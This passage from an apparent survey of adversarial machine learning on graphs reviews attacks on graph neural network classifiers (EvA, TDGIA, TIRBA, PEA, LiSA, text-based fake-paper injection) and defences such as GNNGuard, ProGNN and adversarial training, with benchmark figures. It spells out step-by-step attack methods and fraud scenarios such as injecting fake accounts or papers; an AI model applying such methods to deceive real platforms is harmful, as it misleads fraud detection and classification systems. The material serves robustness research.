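| WikiCS | 74.6% → 35.4% | 72.8% → 49.7% | 73.3% → 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% → 15.8% | 40.0% → 28.4% | 37.8% → 33.8% |

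On Cora-ML, self-training alone raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack from 57.0% to 65.5%, and adversarial training added another 8.9 points. For a GCN, adversarial training added only 3.6 points over self-training. So attacking the graph during training improves robustness in this setting, provided that the model is flexible enough to adapt to the attack.

Ordinary accuracy falls little, if at all, on the citation graphs. Compared with normal training, GPRGNN lost 0.2 points on Cora-ML and 0.5 on Citeseer and gained 1.7 on Pubmed. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance with three random splits. GPRGNN lost about two points on Squirrel.

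The choice of training attack also matters. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against PR-BCD, it put almost no weight on odd distances. It mostly kept each node's own information, which travels to a neighbour and back in two steps. The model became robust largely by ignoring the graph. When trained against LR-BCD instead, it continued to use information from neighbouring nodes. A defender who trains against unrealistically strong attacks may therefore lose the benefit of the graph.

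The results are weakest on OGB-arXiv, where the training attack changed 5% of the links. Training against LR-BCD improved GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, depending on the budget, and lowered its accuracy without an attack by 1.0 point. Under PR-BCD, the same model did worse than a normally trained one at every budget tested. With 10% of the links changed, for instance, it scored 48.4% compared with 50.3%. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is responsible, since even 1% of its links is a large number of changes. The evidence in favor of adversarial training on unseen nodes therefore comes mainly from small graphs.

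### Evolving an attack

Geisler and colleagues point out that all these figures are upper bounds, because the worst permitted attack may reduce accuracy more than the one PR-BCD finds.

Results from Gosch and colleagues had already suggested that PR-BCD fell well short of the strongest possible attack. They also tested a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With 25% of the links changed on Cora-ML, LR-BCD reduced the GAT's accuracy to 27.1%, while PR-BCD reduced it only to 33.1%. PR-BCD is less restricted and can make every set of changes that LR-BCD can, so it had failed to find a stronger attack that was available to it.

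In July 2025, Akhondzadeh and colleagues introduced EvA, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm instead of the gradient. The algorithm keeps many candidate solutions, combines the better ones and adds random variation. Dai and colleagues had tried a genetic algorithm as a baseline in 2018, without much success. EvA has four parts.

EvA encodes each candidate attack as a list of node pairs whose connections it will flip. If the budget is 40 changes, each list has 40 entries, so no candidate can exceed the budget. Memory use depends on the length and number of the lists, not on the number of possible pairs. EvA normally keeps 1,024 lists, which start out random except that every pair includes at least one node under attack.

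EvA calculates the fitness of each list by making its changes, running the trained model and measuring the model's accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower accuracy means higher fitness. Nothing has to be differentiable, so the search doesn't need fractional links or a differentiable substitute for the number of mistakes.

**Crossover.** EvA picks two lists at random and makes the better one a parent, then chooses a second parent the same way. It cuts both parents at the same places and joins alternate pieces, so changes that work well together can be passed on together. For example, with one cut in the middle, the lists (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) produce (a, b, g, h).

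EvA's targeted mutation replaces about 1% of the entries with new random node pairs. One node in each new pair must be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, because a pair far from every attacked node would waste budget. The other can be any node, including one the model already misclassifies.

An experiment on Cora-ML tested targeted mutation and the choice of fitness separately and together. With 10% of the links changed, a basic genetic search with cross-entropy as its fitness lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 76.9%. Adding targeted mutation lowered it to 68.8%. Using accuracy as the fitness instead lowered it to 48.3% without targeted mutation and 42.0% with it. Most of the improvement over the 2018 approach therefore came from using accuracy as the fitness.

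When the attacker targets a single node, accuracy can only be 0 or 1 and cannot guide the search, so EvA uses the tanh margin instead. With up to ten changes per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed to flip 16 nodes and EvA failed to flip two.

### How much more damage EvA does

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also built a version of EvA with a local limit, which stops a node's degree from growing by more than half. When a candidate breaks the limit, this version keeps the links that appear most often across the population. The table shows the accuracy of a normally trained GCN on unseen nodes in Cora-ML, averaged over five splits.

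| Links changed | PR-BCD | EvA | LR-BCD | EvA with local limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 69.8% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 57.4% | 52.9% |

With a 5% budget, EvA lowers the GCN's accuracy by 28 points, or about 79 of the 281 test papers. This takes about 76 changes under Akhondzadeh and colleagues' definition of the budget, which counts every link that touches a test paper, and would take about 40 under Gosch and colleagues' definition. PR-BCD gives almost the same accuracies in both studies at equal percentages, so the actual budgets may have been closer than the definitions suggest. Under either definition, each change causes roughly one or two extra mistakes on average. A change can cause more than one because a false link between two test papers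 affects both, and a two-layer GCN passes the effect on to their neighbours.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowers accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, but the gap varies widely. With 15% of the links changed on Cora-ML, a GAT's accuracy fell to 39.9% under PR-BCD and to 9.4% under EvA, which fits the earlier sign that gradients work poorly on that model. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, with 10% of the links changed, the gap was less than two percentage points, smaller than the uncertainty in EvA's result.

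EvA doesn't always beat other attacks, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Under a local limit on Pubmed, EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy more than LR-BCD did at a 5% budget but less at 15%, where accuracy was 61.0% under EvA and 56.8% under LR-BCD. On OGB-arXiv, with 1% of the links changed, accuracy was 66.9% under basic EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. EvA did more damage there only after Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the attacked nodes into 98 groups and attacked them in turn, which lowered accuracy to 61.1%. Splitting the nodes this way also made PR-BCD much stronger.

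EvA's advantage nearly disappears in the transductive setting. With 15% of the links in Cora-ML changed, a GCN's accuracy was between 58.7% and 60.8% under EvA, PR-BCD and LR-BCD. At 20%, it was between 56.1% and 57.4%, and PR-BCD lowered it the most. EvA's ranking on known nodes therefore can't be inferred from its large lead in the inductive tests.

### Robust against which attack?

Adversarial training still helps against EvA, but the accuracy it delivers is lower than PR-BCD suggests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained GPRGNN against LR-BCD and attacked it on Cora-ML with 10% of the links changed:

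| Attack | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| LR-BCD | 62.6% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| EvA | 42.2% | 56.6% |

Testing the defended model only with LR-BCD would overstate its robustness, because its accuracy is 71% under that attack but 57% under EvA with the same global budget. Some of that difference arises because EvA ignores the local limit here. The comparison with PR-BCD is fairer, and accuracy is still ten points lower under EvA. Despite this lower accuracy, adversarial training still helps, adding 9 points under PR-BCD and 14 under EvA. Training against EvA itself brought no clear further gain.

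Part of the explanation is that the attacks target different nodes. PR-BCD, guided by the tanh margin, concentrates on nodes with few links and small margins. EvA uses more of its budget on well-connected nodes and on nodes with larger margins, which a gradient-based search is unlikely to choose. EvA also became stronger with more computation, in the form of larger populations and more rounds, while larger blocks and more steps hardly helped PR-BCD. A robustness figure therefore depends on the attack's running time as well as its design, and EvA's figures, too, are only upper bounds on robustness. Ngo and colleagues also find that the best test-time attack varies with the graph and the model, with Nettack ahead in 12 of 20 tests on Cora and PR-BCD in 5 of 10 on Squirrel.

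### Attackers with less access

EvA is formally a black-box attack because all it needs from the model is predicted labels. But with 1,024 candidates over 500 rounds, it evaluates about half a million altered versions of the graph. An outside attacker could not submit that many to a running service unnoticed, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries can be unrealistic. Computing the fitness also requires the true labels of the attacked nodes. EvA is therefore more useful to a developer testing a model than to a fraudster.

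One experiment restricts which nodes the attacker can use. It simulates someone who buys 1,000 accounts on a social network to influence how a model classifies other users, using 1,000 random control nodes and 1,500 random targets from OGB-arXiv. With a budget of 1%, accuracy on the targets fell to 59.3% under EvA and 64.9% under PR-BCD. At 5%, the two accuracies differed by less than a percentage point.

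*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attacks graphs with several kinds of links and nodes, such as papers, authors and venues, without querying the model. The attacker sees only the targets' direct links, the features of the nodes involved and the targets' true labels, and trains a surrogate model on this fragment. Each change replaces one of the target's links with another of the same kind, so the target's degree stays the same. Gao and colleagues report competitive success rates against five types of model. They test changes made after training, but the attack isn't specifically designed for nodes absent from training.

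An attack can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change links to make a trained model's confidence misleading while keeping its predicted labels the same. The attack assumes full access to the model. In their example, a fraudster links an account to both honest and fraudulent users, which lowers the account's fraud score from 99% to 60%. The model still labels the account fraudulent, but an automated system that responds only to high scores would not act on it.

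## Attacks that add new nodes

Most of the attacks described so far change links between existing nodes, which an outsider often can't do. An outsider can't create a friendship between two strangers on a social network, but almost anyone can open an account and send requests. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) note in *TDGIA* that a paper's references are hard to change after publication, but a fraudster can publish fake papers that cite it.

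Most experiments ignore the direction of citations, so a fake paper that cites the target becomes the target's neighbour. A model that passed information only from cited papers to citing papers would prevent the fake paper from affecting the target this way, but it would also lose information from real papers that later cite the target.

Attackers can target a model that accepts unseen nodes by adding fake ones, even if the model is not retrained. The memory defence can protect the predictions for old papers, but not those for genuine papers that arrive alongside the fake ones.

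Zou and colleagues prove that adding nodes can change some prediction of any model that uses links and doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Because such a model uses links, there are two graphs with the same features but different links in which it gives node i different labels. Joining them at node i produces a graph that extends each original by adding nodes. If adding nodes never changed a prediction, node i would have to keep both labels, which is impossible. The proof doesn't establish whether an attacker can flip a particular node, or how many new nodes that would take.

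### The formal problem

Injection enlarges both matrices. With semicolons separating the rows of blocks, they become

A′ = [ A, V ; Vᵀ, B ] and X′ = [ X ; N ]

V holds the links between existing and new nodes, B the links among the new nodes, and N the new nodes' features. The attacker chooses V, B and N to minimise the number of correct predictions on the target nodes, but can't change the existing links A or the existing nodes' features X. The attacker can add at most b nodes, each with at most m links, and the new nodes' features must stay within a permitted range.

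The KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to attack a model by adding nodes to a citation graph with 659,574 nodes. They could add 500 nodes, less than 0.1% of the original number, with up to 100 links each. This allowed 50,000 links, enough for one to each of the 50,000 test papers. The real features ranged from −1.74 to 1.63, and the new ones had to lie between −1 and 1. Because this limit applied to each feature separately, it still permitted combinations that no real paper has.

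### TDGIA, step by step

Zou and colleagues designed TDGIA for the competition's setting, in which the attacker sees the graph and the training labels but has no access to the model. It works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate GCN and record its predicted label for each target.
2. Score how exposed each target v is, using its degree d(v): λ(v) = k₁/√(m d(v)) + k₂/d(v). The first term approximates the weight that a GCN would give a new neighbour with m links, and the second the weight in a plain average.
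3. Multiply λ(v) by αp(v) + 1 − α, where p(v) is the surrogate's current probability for the recorded label.
4. Link a small batch of new nodes to the targets with the highest scores.
5. Adjust the batch's features by gradient descent to reduce the average of max(r + ln p(v), 0)² over the targets.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

With m = 100, a target with one link gets 0.1 for the first term and 1 for the second, before the constants k₁ and k₂ are applied. A target with 25 links gets 0.02 and 0.04, so the attack favours papers with few links. Step 3 ranks targets lower if earlier batches have already flipped them, because their p(v) is now low. The loss in step 5 has a similar effect, because it drops to zero once p(v) falls below e⁻ʳ and the attack stops optimising against a target it has already flipped.

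TDGIA reduced the average accuracy of the competition's 12 best defences from 68.6% to 60.5%, with the most robust models weighted most heavily. The best competition entry reduced it to 64.9%. On OGB-arXiv, TDGIA reduced the average accuracy of seven models from 71.3% to 58.5%, while the next-best attack reduced it to 67.0%. Attaching the new nodes at weak points, rather than spreading the links evenly, almost doubled the damage on the competition graph. Defences made an even larger difference, since most of the leading attacks could reduce an undefended GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to below 35% but rarely reduced that of the defended models by more than four points.

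### Why fake nodes stand out

In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that, against a linear GNN with fixed weights, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge-editing attack with the same budget. Suppose an edge-editing attacker links target node u to a distant node v. An injecting attacker can instead add a node w, link it to both, and choose w's features so that u's output changes by the same amount. The injecting attacker can then adjust those features to do more harm.

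In the averaging example, the target had a score of 0.4, and an attacker needed two links to existing nodes with signals of −1. If the permitted features allow a new node with a signal of −1.5, one link to it lowers the score to (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5)/4 = −0.075. The theorem's comparison favors injection, though, because it counts a new node, with two links and its features, as equal to one changed link.

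The freedom to choose a new node's features also makes the node conspicuous. As the attack optimises these features, they become less similar to the target's, whereas linked nodes in the graph usually have similar features. A defender can therefore drop links between nodes whose features are too dissimilar. Chen and colleagues prove that such a filter can make node injection less harmful than edge editing, although the proof assumes that each node's features encode its label exactly.

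Their answer for the attacker is the harmonious adversarial objective, which rewards fake nodes for fitting in:

maximise loss( f(G′) ) + λ × average of h(w) over the new nodes

Here h(w) is the cosine similarity between w's features and the degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and λ sets how much this similarity counts. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on nodes absent from training, with the model's weights fixed. The table shows the accuracy of the best model that filters out links between dissimilar nodes. "Computers" is a graph that links products customers buy together.

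| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with harmonious objective | Network that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| OGB-arXiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

The filter stopped most of the original attack but not the revised one. Under the revised attack, ignoring the links would have given better results on all four graphs. Models that added layer normalisation and adversarial training held up better, and the best of them still reached 79.5% accuracy on Cora and 63.6% on OGB-arXiv.

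The new objective does somewhat less damage to undefended models. Across all the models tested on Cora, it lowered average accuracy under TDGIA only from 66.9% to 65.2%, so its advantage is mainly against filters.

A fake node can pass a similarity filter without resembling its target much. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculate this in *Intruding with Words* for features that record which words a paper contains. If the target has k words, the fake paper has m, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above c, then about m − c√(mk) of the fake paper's words can come from other topics. With 20 words in each paper and c = 0.12, the fake paper must share three words with the target, and the attacker can choose the other 17 to mislead the model.

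### One new node with one link

Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, give the attacker one new node with one link for each target. Their method, TIRBA, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that proposes features for the new node. The attacker queries the trained model to see how its prediction scores for the target change. The reward is the increase in loss, measured against the model's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. A second network estimates how promising the current state is, which makes the learning more stable. To narrow the search, TIRBA pushes the new node's features towards the average for the class that the model ranks second for the target.

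The table shows how often a GCN misclassified the targets. G²A2C is an earlier attack based on reinforcement learning, and the PGD attack uses gradients to optimise the new node's features.

| Graph | No attack | Random node | G²A2C | PGD | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% | 48.0% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 53.7% | 58.6% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 35.2% | 52.4% | 58.9% |
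| Pubmed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 81.2% | 69.2% | 88.8% |

On the first three graphs, well-chosen features make a large difference. On Pubmed, even a random node causes most of the damage, so the method accounts for much less of the 88.8%. One possible reason is that Pubmed's features are continuous, and a random node may have values unlike those of any real paper.

These tests measure only TIRBA's search for features, although Lan and Yuan present it as a joint search over features and links. The new node's one link always goes to the target, so there was no link to choose. TIRBA's features can also be fractions between 0 and 1, which don't correspond to a word list.

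### Many weak links from one query

*PEANUT*'s attack, PEA, needs only one query, but that query must return the model's output for every node. In its basic form the new nodes have no features at all. They do harm as relays, since a two-layer model can pass a signal from one real paper to a fake one and on to another real paper. Papers that have nothing to do with each other then influence each other's predictions. In the linear model, if the existing link weights stay the same, the outputs shift by

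V Vᵀ X W

where V now holds the strengths of the new links. For a fixed sum of squared strengths, the shift is largest when the strengths follow the top eigenvector of HHᵀ, with H = XW. The attacker doesn't know W, so PEA uses the observed outputs Z in place of H.

With new nodes equal to 5% of Cora, PEA lowered a linear GCN's accuracy by 41.6 points, compared with 16.0 for TDGIA. At 1%, PEA lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, half as much as TDGIA. Random link strengths lowered accuracy by 33.3 points at 5%, so the eigenvector accounts for only a small part of the drop.

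The budget explains much more. At 5%, the squared strengths on Cora may add up to about 625. An attacker could use this for 625 whole links, or for about 366,000 links with a strength of 0.04 each, whose total strength of about 15,000 is nearly three times that of all the links in Cora. PEA's actual total is lower because its links vary in strength and it drops the negative ones, but it still has a large advantage over attacks that use whole links. A platform that records friendships as yes or no cannot store a link of strength 0.04. *PEANUT* acknowledges this limitation and recommends that implementations check their input.

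Filtering also works well as a defence. When the fake nodes had features sampled from real papers, PEA lowered the model's accuracy by 45.7 points at 5%. After a filter removed links between papers with few words in common, the drop was 0.4 points. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, lost 3.1 points to fake nodes without features and 54.5 points to fake nodes with random features.

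### Would the target accept the link?

An author can cite a paper without its authors' consent, and a fake profile in a recommender can rate any film, but a friendship requires the other person to agree. Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka (2025) object in *LiSA* that most injection research assumes every link succeeds. Their attacker adds a small group of fake accounts with no links outside the group and tries to get the platform's link recommender to suggest them to the target.

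The recommender suggests accounts whose internal representations resemble the target's, but an account usually has to differ from the target to mislead the classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that the fake nodes from an ordinary injection attack tended to differ from their targets, so the recommender, a little like a homophily filter, would rarely suggest them.

LiSA trains two surrogates, one for link recommendation and one for classification. It then alternately adjusts the fake accounts' features and the links among them, to reduce a weighted sum of two losses. One loss falls as the recommender becomes more likely to suggest the fake accounts, and the other as the classifier moves towards its second choice for the target. Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 targets per graph, one at a time, with five fake nodes each. These are the results for a GCN classifier and a recommender of the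 same type as the surrogate:

| Graph | Targets linked to a fake node | Misclassified before | Misclassified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.3% | 18.7% | 48.6% |
| Pubmed | 82.3% | 21.6% | 68.5% |
| Amazon-Photo | 31.0% | 7.7% | 30.4% |
| Amazon-Computers | 34.0% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Facebook pages | 50.4% | 11.7% | 48.0% |

LiSA did about as well as an ordinary injection attack in which half the links succeed, and much better than one in which only a tenth do. But the experiment assumes each target links to all of the recommender's top three suggestions. Real users turn many suggestions down, so the figures in the first column are closer to the share of targets who would see a fake account than to the share who would befriend one.

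### Queries and knowledge of the graph

Each of these attacks is "black-box", but they need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries to the real model |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | Whole graph, training and validation labels | None |
| TIRBA | Target's surroundings, features of nodes in other classes | Repeated, returning scores |
| PEA | The model's output for every node | One |
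| LiSA | Whole graph, some labels | None |

The number of queries an attack needs is a poor measure of how realistic it is. PEA's single query reveals more than an ordinary user of a social network could see, although someone with access to an internal service might see it. TIRBA needs less information from each query, but on a live network each trial would require injecting a node. The attacker would have to open an account, get the target to accept it, wait for the platform to recompute its predictions and read the target's new score, if the platform shows one. Repeating this would be slow and would leave a trail of discarded accounts.

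TDGIA and LiSA use surrogate models instead of querying the target model, but both need the whole graph, which few outsiders could get from a social network. LiSA's computation also grows with the square of the number of nodes. One attack on the Facebook graph, which has 22,470 nodes, took 17 minutes.

### Turning features into text

Attackers upload papers or profiles rather than rows of numbers, so Lei and colleagues asked whether anyone could write text that produces the features an attack needs. They tested unseen nodes with the model's weights fixed, first using features from a language model called GTR. On Cora, a GCN with these features classified 87.2% of nodes correctly. The best attack that set the feature values directly reduced this to 31.1%.

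Converting the numbers back into text with a program built for that purpose produced incoherent text and lowered accuracy only to about 66%. Most combinations of numbers don't correspond to any readable text, so the conversion changed them substantially. Asking GPT-3.5 to write misleading papers produced readable text, but accuracy stayed above 80%.

Their third method, WTGIA, starts from a vocabulary of 500 words. It chooses which words the fake paper should contain, then has a language model write a text that includes them and, where possible, avoids the rest of the vocabulary. Against a GCN that used the same vocabulary, one version reduced accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to 48.3%. Requiring more words made the attack stronger in theory, but the language model then left more of them out. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best when it required about 50 words, or 10% of the vocabulary.

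This attack is limited because the attacker doesn't know how the defender will process the text. When the defender used GTR instead of word lists, the same fake papers reduced accuracy only from 87.2% to 78.2%. Newer language models should be better at fitting awkward words into readable text, but the attacker still wouldn't know which features the defender uses. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) relies less on surrogates and uses a language model to write text that differs from a target's neighbourhood but stays on a plausible topic. On two datasets, it reports better results than earlier attacks.

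*GRAPHTEXTACK* describes a poisoning attack that avoids the conversion by sampling the new nodes' features from existing nodes of a chosen class. On Cora, adding fake nodes equal to 1% of the graph lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 74.0%, about as much as the strongest of three attacks that rewrote every node's text. At 5%, accuracy fell to 62.0%. On OGB-arXiv, the 5% attack was only slightly stronger than an adapted TDGIA, lowering accuracy to 66.6% compared with 67.0%. If the attacker copies a real paper's features exactly, the obvious text to match them is that paper's own, which a duplicate check would catch.

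A defender who has the papers' text can also classify them with a language model instead of a GNN. In Lei and colleagues' test on Cora, the accuracy of a language model that read the target and a sample of its neighbours fell from 78.6% to 74.8% under WTGIA. On Pubmed, a language model that read only the target's text was 89.8% accurate, the same as when it also read the neighbours. A defender can therefore ignore the links on Pubmed without losing accuracy, which prevents fake neighbours from affecting the answer.

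## How attacks and defences fare under fairer tests and formal proofs

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose how it is first tested. They may attack an untuned model or pick targets that are easy to flip. Ngo and colleagues therefore re-tested seven attacks in 2026 under the same procedure, on six graphs, against four undefended and nine defended models.

They first tuned every model on the clean graph, choosing settings such as the number of layers by accuracy on the validation nodes. Tuning took 354,501 of the study's 453,461 training runs. They then attacked 50 correctly classified nodes one at a time: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. Each attack could change one to five links, which the attackers chose using a surrogate model.

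### What a few changed links can do

With one change per target, Nettack flipped the predictions for 27.76% of targets when the model's weights stayed fixed and 32.48% after retraining. These are averages over Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the four undefended models. With five changes, error rates reached about 70% on Cora and Citeseer. The original experiments allowed Nettack two more changes than the target had links, and a retrained GCN classified only 1% of its Cora-ML targets correctly.

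Poisoning may explain only part of the 4.7-point difference between the two averages. Retraining alone can change the prediction for a node near the decision boundary, and a fifth of the targets were chosen for their small margins. The procedure has no control run that retrains on the clean graph.

Well-connected targets were much harder to flip, with error rates after retraining of only 5% to 28% even without a defence. On Cora, three of the stronger attacks flipped 88% of targets with one link, 61% of those with five, 31% of those with ten and 18% of those with fifteen. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how fragile GNNs are by ignoring degree when choosing targets.

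That conclusion depends on the fixed budget. When Zügner and colleagues let the budget grow with degree, they found high-degree nodes only slightly harder to flip. A fixed budget makes sense if each false link takes the attacker the same effort, as when the attacker must persuade real users to accept friend requests.

Skipping tuning also raised or lowered an attack's success rate, by about 5 points on average and by up to 19 in individual cases.

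### A naive attack that often wins

One of the seven attacks, L¹D-RND, is a deliberately simple baseline that uses no surrogate and no gradients. It chooses at random whether to add or remove a link at the target. To add one, it randomly samples other nodes and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values.

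On undefended citation graphs, the baseline was usually the weakest of the seven attacks. A GCN gives well-connected neighbours little weight, so a link to a hub should do little harm. With one change on Cora, the baseline flipped 13% of a GCN's targets, while the other attacks flipped 26% to 32%. But when only one change was allowed, it was the best attack on PNA, a model that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours.

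Against defended models, the baseline had the highest error rate in 19 of 45 cases with fixed weights and 18 of 45 after retraining. It did best against GRAND, a defence that trains on copies of the graph with randomly blanked features, where it had the highest error rate in 26 of 30 cases. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are built to handle the kind of changes that optimised attacks make and cope less well with others. The results show that the optimised attacks lose most of their advantage once a defence is in place, at least if the attacker doesn't know about it, but not that the baseline is a strong attack.

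### Other graphs, other rankings

The ranking of the attacks nearly reverses on heterophilous graphs, where links often join nodes with different labels. The table gives each attack's average rank among the seven on undefended models, and the share of target nodes whose predicted label flipped after one change when the GCN's weights were fixed. FGA, the fast gradient attack, changes the link with the most promising gradient.

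| Attack | Rank, homophilous graphs | Rank, heterophilous graphs | Flipped on Cora | Flipped on Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| Naive baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 | 13.2% | 24.9% |

PR-BCD flipped 70% of the GCN's targets on Squirrel with one change, although the graph has about 42 edges per node. This is probably because the GCN can barely classify Squirrel's nodes. It got only 42% of unseen nodes right in the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, so many of its correct predictions probably have thin margins. The results also vary widely between runs. The baseline's 24.9% has a standard deviation of 33 points, so the exact ranks on these graphs aren't reliable. Nettack's collapse is too large to be noise, so its record on citation graphs may not hold elsewhere.

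On OGB-arXiv, only three attacks and two models finished within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a value for every pair of nodes. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target, while SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target, needed about half a second. SGA was also the most effective of the three that finished. With the weights fixed, it flipped 37% of a GCN's targets with one change and 59% with five. It flipped 41% and 71% of GraphSAGE's targets, although GraphSAGE was the most robust undefended model on the small citation graphs. With five changes, PR-BCD flipped only 39% of the GCN's targets and 28% of GraphSAGE's, but it chose those changes using a GCN surrogate. These results come from a single data split.

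The whole benchmark is transductive, so in the tests with fixed weights, a defender with a stored copy of the graph could undo every change. Ngo and colleagues also leave out attacks designed against a particular defence, because they wanted to model a contest in which neither side knows the other's method. That choice matters most for the defence that performed best.

### Filtering links and cleaning the graph

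Similarity filters, which Chen and colleagues tested against fake nodes, can also remove false links between existing nodes. Jaccard-GCN filters the graph once, before training. For each pair of linked papers, it divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either, and deletes the link if the result is too low.

GNNGuard repeats the check before every layer of the model. In the version of its code that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

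1. Compute the cosine similarity between the current lists of numbers of each pair of linked nodes, and drop the link if the similarity is below 0.1.
2. For each node, divide the remaining similarities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Give the node itself a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of links left, and replace every weight w with eʷ.
4. Blend the results with the weights from the previous layer, scale them by degree as a GCN does, and run the layer.

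Suppose a paper has a genuine neighbour with a similarity of 0.4 and two false ones at 0.05 and 0.1. GNNGuard drops the link to the false neighbour at 0.05. Step 2 gives the genuine link 0.8 and the remaining false link 0.2, and step 3 turns these into 2.2 and 1.2. The surviving false neighbour has more than half the weight of the genuine one, although it is only a quarter as similar. Step 3 puts every surviving link between 1 and 2.7, so most of the protection comes from the threshold.

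Other defences try to learn a cleaner graph. ProGNN starts from the adjacency matrix A that it receives and trains a second matrix S, whose entries can be fractions, together with the GCN's weights. It adjusts S to reduce

classification loss + β₁ ‖S − A‖² + (β₂/2) Σ S(i,j) ‖ xᵢ/√d(i) − xⱼ/√d(j) ‖²

where xᵢ is the feature list of node i and d(i) its degree in S. The second term keeps S close to the original graph, and the third penalises strong links between nodes with different features. After each adjustment, ProGNN simplifies S in two ways. It shrinks the matrix's singular values, which suppresses links that don't fit the main patterns of the graph, and it moves every entry towards zero, which removes weak links. Repeating this for a matrix with a row and a column for every node is slow, so the method suits only small graphs.

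GARNET, a newer method, also rebuilds the graph from its main patterns and then prunes it. The table shows how often a single change flipped the prediction for a target in the 2026 benchmark with the model's weights fixed, averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN without a defence | 26.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8% | 19.6% | 28.5% |
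| GARNET | 18.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

GNNGuard averages 5.01% over the three graphs, and 5.92% after retraining. With five changes, the error rises to 17.6%, averaged over both kinds of test.

GNNGuard's success depends on homophily. On Squirrel, one change flipped the predictions for about 31% of targets. On Chameleon, no attack flipped any, because GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph and changes to links could no longer affect the model. It gets a perfect score here because the benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. This is an extreme case of the over-robustness that Gosch and colleagues described.

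Removing links also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, scored the links in Citeseer by how unstable they made a trained model's internal representation and deleted the worst 20%. This reduced the GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. An attack that added 678 links also reduced the original model's accuracy to 66.2%, and it left the pruned model at 66.3%. The defence therefore did about as much damage as the attack. Wang computed the added links on the unpruned graph, so the attack wasn't designed to get past the pruning.

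### When the attacker knows the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category. The seven included GNNGuard, Jaccard-GCN and ProGNN. They attacked both single nodes and the whole graph, before and after training, on the Cora-ML and Citeseer datasets.

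They summarised each result as the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of changes. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, because below that accuracy the defender would do better to discard the graph. The adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average compared with attacks copied over from an undefended GCN. This is a relative drop in the area, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. Under attacks on the whole graph, nearly half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned, undefended GCN.

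The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with an approximation built from its main patterns. Attacks copied from a GCN are less effective because the approximation removes some of the links they change. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead scored each possible link by how well it fitted those patterns and concentrated on links that would survive, often to well-connected nodes. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML then reduced accuracy to below 24%. The first version of this attack took three days to work out, compared with half an hour for the one on Jaccard-GCN.

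An attacker who knows GNNGuard has two obvious ways around it. The first is to choose false neighbours that pass the threshold. Lei and colleagues calculated that a few shared words can be enough for fake papers to do this. The second is to delete genuine links, which a filter can't restore. The strongest attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues found against GNNGuard relied unusually heavily on deletions.

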